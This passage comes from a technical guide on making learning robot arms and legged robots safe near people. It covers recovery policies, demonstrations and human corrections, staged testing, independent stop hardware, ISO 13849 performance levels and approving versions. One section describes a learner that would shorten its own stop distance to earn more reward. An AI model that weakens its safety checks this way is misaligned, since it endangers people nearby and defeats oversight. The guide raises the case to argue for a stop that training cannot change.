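|---|---|---|
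| Standard algorithm, no recovery | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Recovery with the 2022 data rule | 55,202 | 5,410 |
| Constrained policy optimisation, no recovery | 838 | 37,364 |
| New method with recovery | 866 | 830 |

Ant fell more often with the older data rule and a weak recovery policy than with no recovery policy. The learner kept returning to positions from which the recovery policy could not save it. The researchers copied only the data handling from Google's system into a different algorithm, so this was not a full test of that system. Constrained policy optimisation prevented falls on Ant about as well as the new method, but earned less than half the reward.

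Even 830 falls would be far too many for a physical robot beside a person, and these counts leave out the trial and error that produced the recovery policies.

In other work, the recovery controller plays a larger part in training the learning policy. *Real-DRL* (2025) pairs the learner with a "teacher", a controller based on a physical model, and reports tests on a real four-legged robot. The teacher takes over to keep the robot safe, and the learner trains on its corrections. *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025) sets three conditions for trusting such a teacher. The teacher must keep the robot within its safety limits, command only motions that the robot can physically perform, and bring the robot back to a region where the learner can safely act alone. These conditions are sensible, but a teacher whose physical model is wrong about the ground may fail to meet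 them just when the robot starts to slip.

### How the guarantees can fail

The guarantees depend on assumptions about the robot that an engineer can check only partly. One is that small changes have small effects. In the gain example, the formula e^(−D²/8) expressed how smooth the engineer expected the curve to be. If overshoot changed twice as quickly with the gain, the formula would be e^(−D²/2). The same first measurement would then give gain 3 an upper estimate of 10.7 mm instead of 6.5 mm, and the rule would forbid the trial. A real arm may start to vibrate suddenly at a certain gain, so measurements at lower gains can make a dangerous gain look safe.

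Contact also changes abruptly, as when a foot slips on the floor or a part drops from the gripper. A model that learned from a thousand steps on dry concrete has little basis for predicting the first step on oil.

The uncertainty estimates may also be wrong. In the race-car experiments, the algorithms treated disagreement between neural networks as a sign of uncertainty, but networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If every recorded part weighed 200 grams, all five networks might agree on a wrong prediction for a 2 kg part. An engineer can test for this by holding back recordings of unusual loads from training and checking how often the true result falls inside the predicted interval. The test still reveals little about conditions that nobody thought to record.

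The proof by Wendl and colleagues assumes that random noise in the robot's motion follows a bell curve, but in simulation they also added uniform disturbances of up to 0.25 to commands that ranged from −1 to 1. The robots stayed within their cost limits as long as the starting policy was cautious enough. However, random disturbances like these tend to cancel out over time, while a lasting fault such as a worn brake makes every stop longer.

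The starting policy is perhaps the hardest requirement to meet, because it has to be safe before the robot has learned anything. Both 2026 methods need a policy that would be safe under every model consistent with the engineer's prior knowledge. A policy that carried light parts safely all week does not qualify if the tray may contain heavy ones. Both proofs also assume that the unknown rules governing the robot's behaviour stay the same from the first episode to the last, so earlier data can become unreliable if someone replaces the gripper pads or mops the floor. The engineer should then widen the intervals or start again from the cautious policy.

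Both methods also train in separate episodes. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively requires manual resets, which carry the same risks here as in the fenced cell.

### Protecting people or only the machine

The models in these studies mostly describe a robot and fixed obstacles. To use one at the workbench, the engineer would have to include the assembler's hands in the state and predict how they will move. The models' assumptions are much less believable for a person than for a motor. An assembler may wait through 500 deliveries and then grab a falling screw. A filter that allows for the worst case doesn't need to predict how the hands will move.

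Cautious exploration can help people by giving that filter better information about the robot. Suppose the engineer doesn't know how quickly the arm brakes with a new gripper. Tests in the empty cell, starting at low speed, give a best estimate of 5 m/s² for its deceleration and a cautious lower limit of 4 m/s². From 1 m/s, the arm needs 10 cm to stop according to the best estimate and 12.5 cm according to the lower limit, so the filter should use 12.5 cm. If the lower limit is valid and the filter also allows for delay and the person's motion, the tests make the shared bench safer without exposing anyone to danger while they run.

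The methods can also protect people if the constraint directly covers the injury and the robot's worst action is already harmless. For example, a weak, padded arm with a separate force limit could learn how gently to set down different parts while the assembler sits nearby. If the statistical model is wrong, the assembler gets an unpleasant bump, but the force limit still prevents injury.

In most other cases, the methods protect only the machine. A recovery policy that prevents nine falls out of ten reduces damage to the robot, but the tenth could still injure anyone nearby, so a legged robot still needs an empty area around it. A drone learning to carry an unknown load needs an empty space below it because its cautious policy can't keep it in the air after a motor fails.

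## Reducing trial and error with demonstrations, simulation and human correction

A robot that already knows roughly how to do its task has less to try out, so it should make fewer dangerous attempts. Engineers can provide this knowledge through simulation, a recorded demonstration or a person who corrects the robot as it works. Suppose a robot trains for 1,000 episodes, each with a 1 in 50 chance of a dangerous motion. The expected number of dangerous motions is 20. If prior knowledge cuts the training to 100 episodes and the chance to 1 in 500, the expected number drops to 0.2.

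That is a large improvement, but it does not guarantee safety. About one training run in five would still include a dangerous motion, and that motion could be as violent as before, because a head start does not limit what the motors can do. The arm still needs the same separate limits on distance, speed and force as an arm that learns from scratch.

### Learning a safer set of movements in simulation

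A simulator that is too crude to teach a robot a task can still teach it which movements to avoid. *SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) used such a simulator to prepare a two-armed robot on wheels for real-world training. The robot's controller normally sends it 17 numbers, ten times a second. In the simulator, the robot learned a set of 1,024 movements, each five seconds long, that replaced these commands.

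The simulated scenes contained little more than a table or a whiteboard, took less than 20 minutes each to build and had no task. The robot earned points for movements with clearly different effects, such as turning the camera or driving the base to another spot. It also received a safety score at every step:

r_safe = −0.01‖a‖² − 0.1‖a − a_prev‖² − 0.2c − 0.05f

The current command is a and the previous one is a_prev, so the first two terms discourage large and jerky commands. The variable c is 1 during a collision, f is 1 when the force on the robot is excessive, and both are otherwise 0. The formula penalizes a collision as much as a jump of 1.4 units in the command, so it discourages collisions but does not forbid them, like the penalties in the reward discussed earlier.

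On the real robot, the set of movements stayed fixed, and a new policy learned to use camera images to choose the next one. It made only 600 choices in fifty minutes of training. The first 60 were random, but each still produced a practised movement instead of random joint commands.

The robot learned four tasks this way: wiping a whiteboard, wiping it with an obstacle in front, pushing rubbish into a tray and sweeping rubbish into a bag. The table totals the results.

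| Training method | Successes in 40 final trials | Safety violations in 200 minutes of real training |
|---|---|---|
| SLAC | 33 | 5 |
| Data from a simulation of the task, then real training | 9 | 130 |
| Real training from scratch | 0 | 45 |
| Simulation of the task only | 8 | No real training |

The method with the most violations also used simulation, so simulator practice alone was not enough. Limiting the robot to a safer set of movements probably made the difference. But Hu and colleagues do not say what counted as a violation, so the table can't show how many would have hurt someone.

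Four of the five violations happened in the whiteboard task with an obstacle, a rubbish bin that was not in the simulated scene. An assembler's hand would be missing from the simulation in the same way, and it also moves. The policy chose a new movement only every five seconds, and the network that carried out each movement received the robot's own state and its position relative to the table or board. Neither could be relied on to respond to a hand that appeared partway through a movement.

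### Learning from one demonstration

A demonstration can keep a robot close to a path that has already worked. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, recorded one successful attempt at each of six tasks, such as inserting a plug or hanging up a spoon. During training, software compared the gripper's position with the recorded path and applied these rules:

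- If the gripper is more than 20 mm from the current section of the path, the software drives it back to within 5 mm. It skips this step if the nearest point would take the gripper backwards.
- If the gripper has advanced less than 5 mm along the path in 20 steps while near the object, the software treats it as stuck. It moves the gripper to a safe point and replays the recorded approach.
- If the robot completes an episode with fewer than 10 interventions, the software switches off all guidance for the rest of training. (This rule applied when every episode started from the same position.)

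After 8 to 45 minutes of training, depending on the task, the robot succeeded in all 50 test attempts at each task. With the same training time and 20 demonstrations to start from, SERL, a widely used package for reinforcement learning on real robots, succeeded in between 0 and 20 of 50 attempts. On five of the six tasks, training with automatic guidance took no longer than with Luo and colleagues' human-corrected method. Learning to hang up the spoon took 35 minutes with automatic guidance and 70 with human correction.

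The rules are less convincing as protection for people, and Liu and colleagues did not count collisions. The person who recorded the path kept clear of obstacles, so a robot that returns to the path also avoids them, as long as nothing has moved since. If the assembler's hand is now resting on the path, the first rule drives the gripper into it. The guidance also stops after one good episode, although a policy can get worse later.

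The limit on the gripper's movement is more useful for safety. In the plug task, the gripper could move only within a box 6 cm wide, 6 cm deep and 17 cm high. If a separate controller enforced a box like this, the gripper could not reach a person outside it, whatever the policy did. The arm's elbow might still extend outside the box, so the engineer would have to limit that too.

In *SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), a robot started from a single video of a person doing a household task, such as putting food in an oven, and tried variations on the person's movements. Before each movement, neural networks trained in simulation estimated the risk of failures such as a collision, excessive force or a dropped object, and the robot chose the variation with the lowest estimated risk. If every variation looked too risky, the robot reversed its last action and tried another way.

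Across seven tasks, a human monitor judged 14.2% of the robot's actions unsafe when it explored without the risk estimates and 0.6% when it used them, which is still about six unsafe actions in every 1,000. The networks learned from simulated scenes of handling objects and driving around, so an engineer has no good reason to trust their estimates for a person who is about to move. Reversing also can't undo every mistake. Bahety and colleagues mention dropped objects, and an injury is a more serious example.

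### How human corrections enter training

When a robot meets a situation that the recorded demonstrations don't cover, a human supervisor can steer the arm out of trouble remotely and then hand back control. Recordings of these takeovers become training data.

The company Physical Intelligence describes its version of the process in detail. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, trained a vision-language-action model to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso with two six-joint arms. Each round of training had four steps:

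1. The robots attempted the task with the current policy. People marked each attempt as a success or failure, and an expert watched some attempts and corrected them.
2. A second network learned from all the recordings to predict how many steps remained until success.
3. Software used these predictions to label each recorded action "positive" or "negative". It labelled every human correction "positive".
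4. The policy trained on all the recordings, with the labels as part of its input. Afterwards it ran with the label set to "positive", so that it would produce the better kind of action.

The label depends on the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the network had predicted. Each step subtracts one point. Suppose the network predicts that a delivery will take another 300 steps, and 50 steps later it predicts another 220. The advantage is −50 − 220 + 300 = 30, so the movement saved 30 steps. The label is positive if the advantage is above a threshold set for the task.

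At 50 commands a second, 30 steps take 0.6 seconds. If the arm saved that time by brushing past the assembler's wrist, the movement would get the same label as a harmless shortcut. Corrections automatically get a positive label, so the policy may also learn to copy a supervisor's clumsy or dangerous takeover.

Amin and colleagues report that training on the robots' attempts and human corrections more than doubled the number of successes per hour on the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. The developer took these measurements itself, and they cover speed and success but not dangerous motions.

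The developers also acknowledge that correction has limits. A human takeover disrupts the robot's attempt, even experts correct inconsistently, and people can't easily improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. Corrections mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot what it would be unlikely to discover alone.

### Deciding how closely to follow a correction

If human corrections are inconsistent, a policy that copies them exactly will copy the inconsistency too. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, found that people corrected some of a robot arm's joints about three times as consistently as others. Their method leaves the pretrained model unchanged and trains a small network that adjusts its commands. Another network predicts how a person would correct each command and how much such corrections vary. Training then tries to keep the adjusted commands within this limit:

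(1/D) Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)²/σᵢ² ≤ 0.3

Here aᵢ is one of the D numbers in the robot's command, âᵢ is the predicted human correction and σᵢ is its predicted variation. In an invented example with two joints, human corrections vary by about 1° for the first joint and 3° for the second. When the other joint matches its prediction exactly, the first may deviate by up to 0.77° and the second by up to 2.3°. The policy can therefore search more widely for better actions where people's corrections vary, while staying close to those corrections where people agree.

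The researchers tested each method in the table on three tasks with a real two-armed robot and one in simulation, running 60 trials per task. The base policy is the pretrained model after learning from demonstrations. DSRL improves it without human corrections, while RLT uses corrections but gives all parts of a command the same weight. The last two columns show how much of the training time a person controlled the robot.

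| Task | Base policy | DSRL | RLT | BEE | Human control, RLT | Human control, BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% | 22.5% | 12.2% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% | 62.1% | 17.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.3% | 65.3% |
| Placing a bowl (simulation) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% | 26.2% | 27.4% |
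| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% | 49.0% | 30.5% |

The success rates for the charger and cloth cover only the final, most precise part of the task. Each method had only 90 episodes of robot data for each real task. With about three times as much online data, RLT reached 96.7% on the charger task. The researchers wrote their own version of RLT because no public one existed, so another team might get different results.

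DAgger, an older method that imitates the corrections directly, reduced success on the charger task from 90% to 63.3%, which supports the idea behind the newer method.

A low rate of human control is a poor measure of safety. The operator took over when the robot was about to fail in a way it could not recover from, so the rate mostly reflects how much help the task needed. The rate would also drop if the operator stopped paying attention. The limit in the formula only guides training. Zhao and colleagues report that the policy kept violating it throughout, which is acceptable for a training aid but would not be for a safety constraint.

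### What a supervisor can prevent

The arm keeps moving while a supervisor recognises a dangerous motion and acts. The operator in the Tempe crash started steering about a second after she looked up. A supervisor who is watching closely with a finger on the stop button should react faster, perhaps in half a second.

Taking over by remote control can be slower than pressing a stop button. In Zhao and colleagues' procedure, the operator gains control at the end of a sequence of 10 or 20 commands. At 30 commands a second, this can cause a delay of up to 0.33 or 0.67 seconds. The table shows how far the workbench arm would travel before stopping if it braked at 5 m/s², as before.

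| Who or what responds | Delay before braking | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor and separate controller | 0.1 s | 20 cm | 3 cm |
| Alert supervisor with a stop button | 0.5 s | 60 cm | 13 cm |
| Surprised supervisor with a stop button | 1 s | 110 cm | 26 cm |
| Surprised supervisor who takes over after a 20-command sequence | Up to 1.67 s | 177 cm | 42 cm |

If the gripper is 30 cm from the assembler's hand and suddenly moves towards it at 1 m/s, it arrives in 0.3 seconds, before even the alert supervisor can stop it. With a supervisor who needs a full second, the arm would have to stay below about 0.29 m/s to stop within 30 cm. That holds only if the hand stays still, and an assembler reaching for a part can close the gap much faster than the arm does.

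A supervisor is far more useful against problems that develop slowly, such as a part working loose in the gripper, an arm that keeps pushing against the tray or a visitor walking towards the bench. People can also recognise dangers that nobody programmed a sensor to detect, like a cable wrapped around the assembler's chair.

A supervisor steering by remote control may also misjudge a distance and injure someone, so the safety filter should check the supervisor's commands just as it checks the policy's. The supervisor also needs a stop button that works immediately and is separate from the teaching controls.

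### Attention over long sessions

The delays in the table are for a supervisor who is watching. Liu and colleagues list fatigue and inconsistent response times among their reasons for replacing human correction with automatic rules, though they did not measure either.

Supervising a robot safely can require more attention than people expect. If the arm makes a dangerous motion in one episode in 500, the 6,000-episode training run from the discussion of probabilistic limits would include about 12 dangerous motions in 100 hours. Even if each one were slow enough to stop in time, the supervisor could miss no more than one in 1,200 to keep the expected number of missed motions at 0.01, in line with the earlier 1% target. A person probably could not maintain that standard, let alone prove it. A supervisor who misses one in ten would let through 1.2 on average.

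Automation complacency, which contributed to the Tempe crash, also becomes more likely as the policy improves and the supervisor has less to do.

Teaching can also conflict with protecting people. Someone correcting how a charger enters a socket is looking at the tip of the charger and may not see a colleague's hand near the robot's elbow. A good teacher also waits to see whether the robot can recover by itself, but a supervisor protecting a person should intervene at the first doubt. If people work within the robot's reach during corrections, someone other than the teacher should watch them, in addition to the automatic safeguards.

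### Learning from recordings and releasing fixed versions

Developers of cars and large robot fleets commonly separate learning from operation. The machines all run a fixed version of the policy and record what happens. Engineers train a new version on those recordings, test it and release it to the fleet. In the fleet study by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, the robots received a new version after every 50 training steps.

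When a policy is deployed in fixed versions, its parameters can't change while someone is standing beside the robot, and engineers can test each version in an empty cell first. A large fleet also encounters rare situations without exploring to find them. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 50 km a day. A situation that occurs once in a million kilometres will appear in their recordings about every 20 days, compared with about every 55 years for a single car.

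Physical Intelligence's account broadly confirms this pattern for robot arms. Its robots record attempts with one version of the policy. The developers add these to all the earlier recordings and train the next version on the combined data. Each training run starts from the same pretrained model so that the policy doesn't drift over many rounds. Even one round often brought a clear improvement.

The same account shows that learning offline does not eliminate trial and error. The recordings came from real robots running imperfect policies, and experts had to intervene in some attempts. Anyone within the robots' reach was exposed to those policies, even though training happened later on another computer.

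Recordings also contain no results for actions that nobody tried. If every recorded delivery was slower than 0.5 m/s, a network may wrongly predict that 1 m/s would work even better. Methods that learn from recordings therefore usually keep the new policy close to the recorded behaviour. Amin and colleagues control this partly through a setting β in the following formula:

new probability of a ∝ p(a) × (p⁺(a)/p(a))^β

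Here p(a) is the probability that the model chooses action a without a label, and p⁺(a) is its probability with the "positive" label. Suppose the model chooses a fast delivery half the time without the label and 60% of the time with it, and otherwise chooses a slow one. With β = 1, which the developers normally use, it chooses the fast delivery 60% of the time, and with β = 5, 88% of the time. The developers warn that such high values can cause aggressive behaviour. Two robots with identical networks can therefore behave quite differently, so a "fixed version" has to include settings like β.

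### Unfamiliar situations after release

A fixed version can still fail when its surroundings change. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviews evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to a scene. According to *VLRLA*, a new camera angle, different lighting or an unfamiliarly worded instruction can reduce a robot's performance. At the workbench, somebody might move a lamp, or a second person might sit down to help.

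Because the version is fixed, every robot that runs it may repeat the same mistake until the next release. Engineers can at least reproduce the fault, which is harder if the policy has changed since it happened. The separate safeguards are still needed after release.

Letting the robot adapt on the spot could shorten the wait. VLRLA, which adapts through a memory of past attempts, averaged 60.6% success on six simulated tasks that were not in its training data, compared with 53.3% for the model it builds on. This gain in success is modest and is not evidence of safety. To keep such an arm behaving as it did when tested, a workshop has to restore the memory to its tested state before each session and prevent the robot from adding to it.

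## Running training sessions and approving new versions

Staff at the workbench need a routine that lets people come closer to the arm only as evidence grows that its safeguards work. The routine below has six stages. The workshop should set the pass marks for each stage before it begins, because it is tempting to lower them when a result falls just short.

| Stage | Start when | Log | Go back when |
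|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk assessment | The task, tools and loads are known | Hazards, safeguards, who agreed to them | The task, tool, load or layout changes: repeat stage 1 |
| 2. Stop and person detection, learner off | Everyone involved has signed the assessment | Stopping times and distances, every detection test, safety settings | A test fails: repair and repeat. The distance doesn't fit the bench: stage 1 |
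| 3. Empty cell | Every test in stage 2 has passed | Policy version, filter activations, dropped parts, gate openings | The arm leaves its permitted space: stage 2 |
| 4. Dummy or instrumented target | The arm rarely drops parts and stays in its space | Closest distance, contact force, missed detections | Force exceeds a limit or the sensor misses the target: stage 2 |
| 5. Trained staff, reduced speed | All measured contacts are within the limits | Stops, interventions, contacts, near misses | Any unexplained near miss: stage 4 |
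| 6. Ordinary users | The workshop has approved a frozen version | The same, plus users' complaints | A safety function fails: stage 2. Stops or near misses increase: the previous version, then stage 5 |

A near miss is an event that could have injured someone but didn't. If someone is injured at any stage, the workshop should end the session and return to the risk assessment.

### Before the learner runs

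OSHA recommends involving the affected workers in the risk assessment and writing a separate one for each installation, even if the equipment is identical. One arm may stand next to a wall, where it could crush someone, and an identical arm may stand next to a walkway. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires a hazard analysis for each new robot or robot task, and the company's safety staff must approve the analysis before work starts. For an arm that learns, a new reward should count as a new task, since a bonus for speed can change the arm's motion as much as a new program would.

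The engineer then specifies what the protective stop must do. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), the specification should include the triggering event, the required reaction, the permitted response time, the behaviour when power fails and the conditions for restarting. At the workbench, the engineer might require the arm to be still within 0.3 seconds of a hand crossing the protective distance, and to keep hold of its part if the power fails.

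The detection of people needs to be tested with standard test pieces, not just by having a colleague wave at the sensor. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes such pieces for laser scanners, cylinders or cones that represent bodies and limbs. Some have a black covering that reflects only 1.8% of the light, like dark corduroy trousers. Others are white or have a reflective surface that can dazzle the sensor. The workbench also needs tests with a gloved hand and with a single finger beside the gripper.

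The engineer can test the stop by replacing the policy with a short program that drives the arm towards a test piece at full permitted speed. The tests should also include faults. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends checking that monitors, limits, fallback controllers and brakes work together when something fails. The engineer could unplug the sensor, freeze the filter's computer or cut the power while the arm carries the heaviest part it handles.

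Humanoids are harder to test because they have to keep their balance while they stop. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that whether a humanoid can stop without falling depends on what it is doing when someone presses the stop button. A new walking policy may put the robot in positions from which the stop fails, so the engineer has to repeat some stop tests after each update. The workbench arm doesn't have this problem if its brakes can stop it from any permitted motion.

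### From the empty cell to ordinary users

The learner first runs in the empty cell, with the filter and all limits active. The dummy stage then shows whether the complete system reacts correctly to something shaped like a person. *HazardArena* (2026), a study of robot policies given hazardous instructions, used an unlit cigarette, a power strip with no mains connection, and a soft mannequin in place of a baby. A supervisor with an emergency stop watched every trial. At the workbench, an engineer could use a rail to move a padded hand with a force sensor inside into the arm's path.

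The first people at the bench should be trained staff who know that the arm is still learning. A separate controller should limit the arm to 250 mm per second, the maximum OSHA gives for programming a robot from within its reach. For that work, OSHA also describes an enabling switch that allows motion only while a person holds it in its middle position. The assembler needs both hands, so a second person should hold the switch. Even with both measures, the supervisor would react too slowly to replace the automatic stop.

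Ordinary users behave less predictably than colleagues who have practised with the arm. Memmesheimer and colleagues tested robots in a library, a park and a pedestrian underpass over three years. In the human-robot interaction tests, they moved from self-selected volunteers to more representative participants in the field. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (2026) similarly advises doing as much testing as possible in the laboratory before testing at the actual site.

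A motor factory in South Korea offers an example of the last stage. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that inserted and soldered cables on a live production line without a fence. The robot had learned parts of the task, each from less than 20 minutes of data, and conventional programs handled the rest. It slowed to 70% of normal speed when a worker came near the table and stopped if anyone entered an inner zone. It produced 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes.

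The robot's work was impressive, but its safety monitor was itself a neural network. Kim and colleagues call the monitor a research prototype, not a certified safety system. A workshop that copies this setup should add a conventional stop as a backup.

### A stop that training cannot change

Suppose the learner could adjust the distance at which the arm stops. Every stop delays a delivery and so reduces the reward. If the learner tried a shorter distance, the arm would stop less often and the reward would rise, so the next update would push towards an even shorter one. The reward would not discourage this until the arm hit someone, and it might not penalise even a collision.

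The stop should have its own sensor, processor and connection to the motors. The policy's computer may read whether the arm has stopped, but it must not be able to change the stop's settings or cancel it. Separate hardware also protects against a single computer crash disabling both the policy and the stop while the arm is moving.

ISO 13849, the international standard for safety-related machine controls, has no procedure for letting a learning system adjust a safeguard. According to DGUV, the standard's rules on changing safety settings through software cover only manual changes by authorised people, not automated ones. The standard also has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence.

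The separate safety controller must also control restarts. When a person has to reset the stop, the controller must check that the button's signal changes, so that taping the button down doesn't restart the arm. In some systems, the controller restarts the arm automatically when the area is clear.

OSHA suggests using a checksum to quickly detect changes to the safety settings. A checksum is a short number calculated from all the settings, and it almost certainly changes if any of them does. Staff can compare it with the approved number before each session.

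### Performance levels

A separate stop can fail too. ISO 13849 grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e, according to how often they fail dangerously. A dangerous failure means that the protection is lost, whether or not anyone is near the robot at the time. Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)* lists the ranges:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the upper limit |
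|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 hours |
| b | 3 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 hours |
| c | 1 in 1 million to 3 in 1 million | 333,000 hours |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1 million hours |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 10 million hours |

The risk assessment sets the required level based on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the harm. DGUV treats harm as scarcely avoidable if the danger develops too quickly, people have no room to move away, or they can't easily perceive the danger. An exploring arm can easily meet the first condition, so the workshop shouldn't count on the assembler to dodge.

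Engineers calculate the failure rate from data on the components and how they are connected. The rates add up along the chain from sensor to controller to motor cut-off. If each of the three has 0.4 dangerous failures per million hours, each is within level d, but the whole chain has 1.2, which is only level c.

Two parallel channels can make a part of the chain much more reliable. Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and a daily test finds any fault. Both channels would then fail independently on the same day about 0.0024 times per million hours. But if 2% of failures disable both channels at once, for example through a power surge, these shared failures add 0.2 per million hours and account for almost all of the remaining risk. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026) gives more precise methods for calculating this for one or two channels, with or without self-tests.

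Training can also wear out the stop. If an early policy triggers it 60 times an hour, a relay in the motor cut-off switches 120,000 times in a 2,000-hour working year. At two stops an hour, it switches 4,000 times. If the manufacturer rates the relay for 600,000 operations, it needs replacing after five years at the higher rate and after 150 years at the lower rate (or sooner, if another limit on its age applies). The engineer should therefore estimate the number of stops in training as well as in finished operation.

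A low calculated failure rate doesn't correct a wrong specification. If someone sets the protective distance 20 cm too short, even a stop function rated at performance level e will still act too late.

### How many safe hours are enough

Counting hours without an accident is a poor substitute for such a calculation. Suppose harmful events occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour. The chance of none in n hours is e^(−λn). The highest rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of seeing no event satisfies

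e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the rate. To show a rate below one per million hours, the workshop would need about three million hours without an event:

| Hours without a harmful event | What they rule out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 hours 10 minutes, as on the motor line | More than one event per 1.7 hours |
| 40 hours, a working week | More than one per 13 hours |
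| 2,000 hours, a working year | More than one per 670 hours |
| 3 million hours | More than one per million hours |

One arm running day and night would need about 342 years to log the hours in the last row, and a hundred arms would need 3.4 years. A single harmful event would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Only hours with a person in reach count as evidence about the risk of injury, which excludes time in the empty cell.

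The workshop can learn more from more frequent events, such as contacts below the force limit or failsafe stops with a hand nearby. These can reveal a problem early, but they can't prove that the injury rate is low, because nobody knows exactly how many near misses correspond to one injury.

### What an update does to old evidence

The calculation also assumes that the robot stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a claim about reliability only if they use the same version of the software. If the workbench arm runs for 1,000 hours, split equally among 500 versions of its policy, the current version has run for only two hours. Its upper bound is 1.5 harmful events per hour, compared with 0.003 if the policy had never changed.

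Discarding the other 998 hours seems wasteful when versions resemble each other. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much old evidence can still count for a car that moves from winter to summer driving. In their example, an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Before any testing, the assessor is also 80% confident that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 traffic situations in each season. The aim is to show that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 situations in summer.

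Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter situations replace only about 120 summer ones. After 200 summer situations, the winter evidence raises the assessor's confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%, and further winter driving adds very little.

In that example, the car's software stayed the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Other methods cover changed software but assume it has probably improved. That assumption is hard to justify for a learning arm, because its policy can suddenly get worse.

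A fixed stop largely avoids the problem if its tests covered the worst case. The stop has not changed across all 500 versions, so those tests and its 1,000 hours of operation still count as evidence of its safety.

### Approving a new version

Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* gives a fairly detailed account of how the company approves updates to Spot, its four-legged robot. The account describes a policy that trained in simulation and helps choose how the robot steps. The company first ran regression tests, which check that a new version can still do what the old one could. The policy had to improve in specific situations and do no worse in hundreds of others.

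The policy then ran on an internal fleet that operates for over 2,000 hours a week on stairs, on different floors and in simulated weather. Engineers recreated falls in simulation where they could and added them to the training or test set. Customers received the policy only after thousands of hours of testing in simulation and on robots.

This process suits falls because they are frequent enough to measure. Spot's older controller went hundreds of hours between falls. At one fall per 400 hours, the fleet would see about five a week, so a clear change in the rate would show within a few months. The same fleet would need about 29 years to show that injuries happen less than once per million hours. The account comes from the company itself and doesn't cover injuries to people.

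The workbench can use a smaller version of the process:

1. **Freeze the candidate.** Save the network together with its settings, camera calibration and any memory of past attempts, under one version number.
2. **Run regression tests.** Repeat the old version's tests in simulation, then in the empty cell and with the dummy. Include every recorded near miss, and keep some test cases out of training.
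3. **Release it to one bench.** Start with trained staff at reduced speed, while other benches keep the old version.
4. **Extend the release gradually.** Add users and benches only if stops, contacts and near misses stay within the agreed limits.
5. **Keep the old version ready.** Practise restoring it, including its settings and memory. Any supervisor should be able to do this without asking permission.

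Memmesheimer and colleagues did not systematically record their robots' software versions, which changed throughout the study, and they acknowledge that nobody can now reproduce the tests exactly. Without such records, nobody in a workshop could tell which policy caused a near miss.

The case for gradual release comes partly from aviation. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that flight tests can support a claim about the first six months of a small fleet, but not about an aircraft type's whole lifetime. Those six months then provide evidence for a claim about a larger fleet. For the arm, 2,000 event-free hours with one frozen version would limit the chance of a harmful event in the next 20 hours to about 3%, but would provide little assurance about the next 2,000. The aviation argument also relies on prior confidence that careful development left no faults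 in the software. A neural network offers much less basis for such confidence, so the arm still needs its separate stop.

During on-robot learning in stage 5, the policy may change every few minutes, which is too often to run the full tests on each version, so the limits and the stop have to protect the person at the bench. Ordinary users should get frozen, approved versions.

### Logs that can reveal a problem

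Besides the records the law requires, the log should link each event to a policy version and a cause. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that logs with too little detail can lead assessors to dangerously overestimate software's reliability, even when they try to be cautious.

A log that only counts the hand detector's errors doesn't show how many were false alarms and how many were missed hands. Four errors in 50,000 decisions might mean that the arm stopped four times for no reason, or that someone could have been hurt four times.

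When the arm stops and nobody is hurt, even a detailed log may not show whether the stop prevented an injury or was unnecessary. The workshop should save a few seconds of sensor data from before each stop so that an engineer can work out what would have happened if the arm had kept moving.

### How sessions go wrong

An increase in filter activations is often the first sign of a worse policy, but a small increase can be due to chance. If the old version caused five activations per 100 deliveries, a new version that is no worse would still cause nine or more about 7% of the time. The same rate over 500 deliveries, or 45 activations, is very unlikely to be chance. The workshop can slow the arm and investigate after nine activations in 100 deliveries, then restore the old version if the higher rate continues. The policy may have become more aggressive, or the assembler may have started reaching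 across the bench.

A sudden drop in activations may mean that somebody has disabled a sensor. A changed checksum or a failed test with the dummy hand at the start of a shift would reveal this. People usually switch a safeguard off for a reason, such as a scanner that reacts to loose sleeves. DGUV notes that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to minimise such motives, so the workshop should restore the sensor and also fix the false alarms.

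The workshop can check the logs to see whether people entered the cell with the power on during resets. If the gate opened 60 times but the motors lost power only 58 times, the workshop should find out what happened on the other two occasions, and preferably fit a gate switch that cuts the power automatically.

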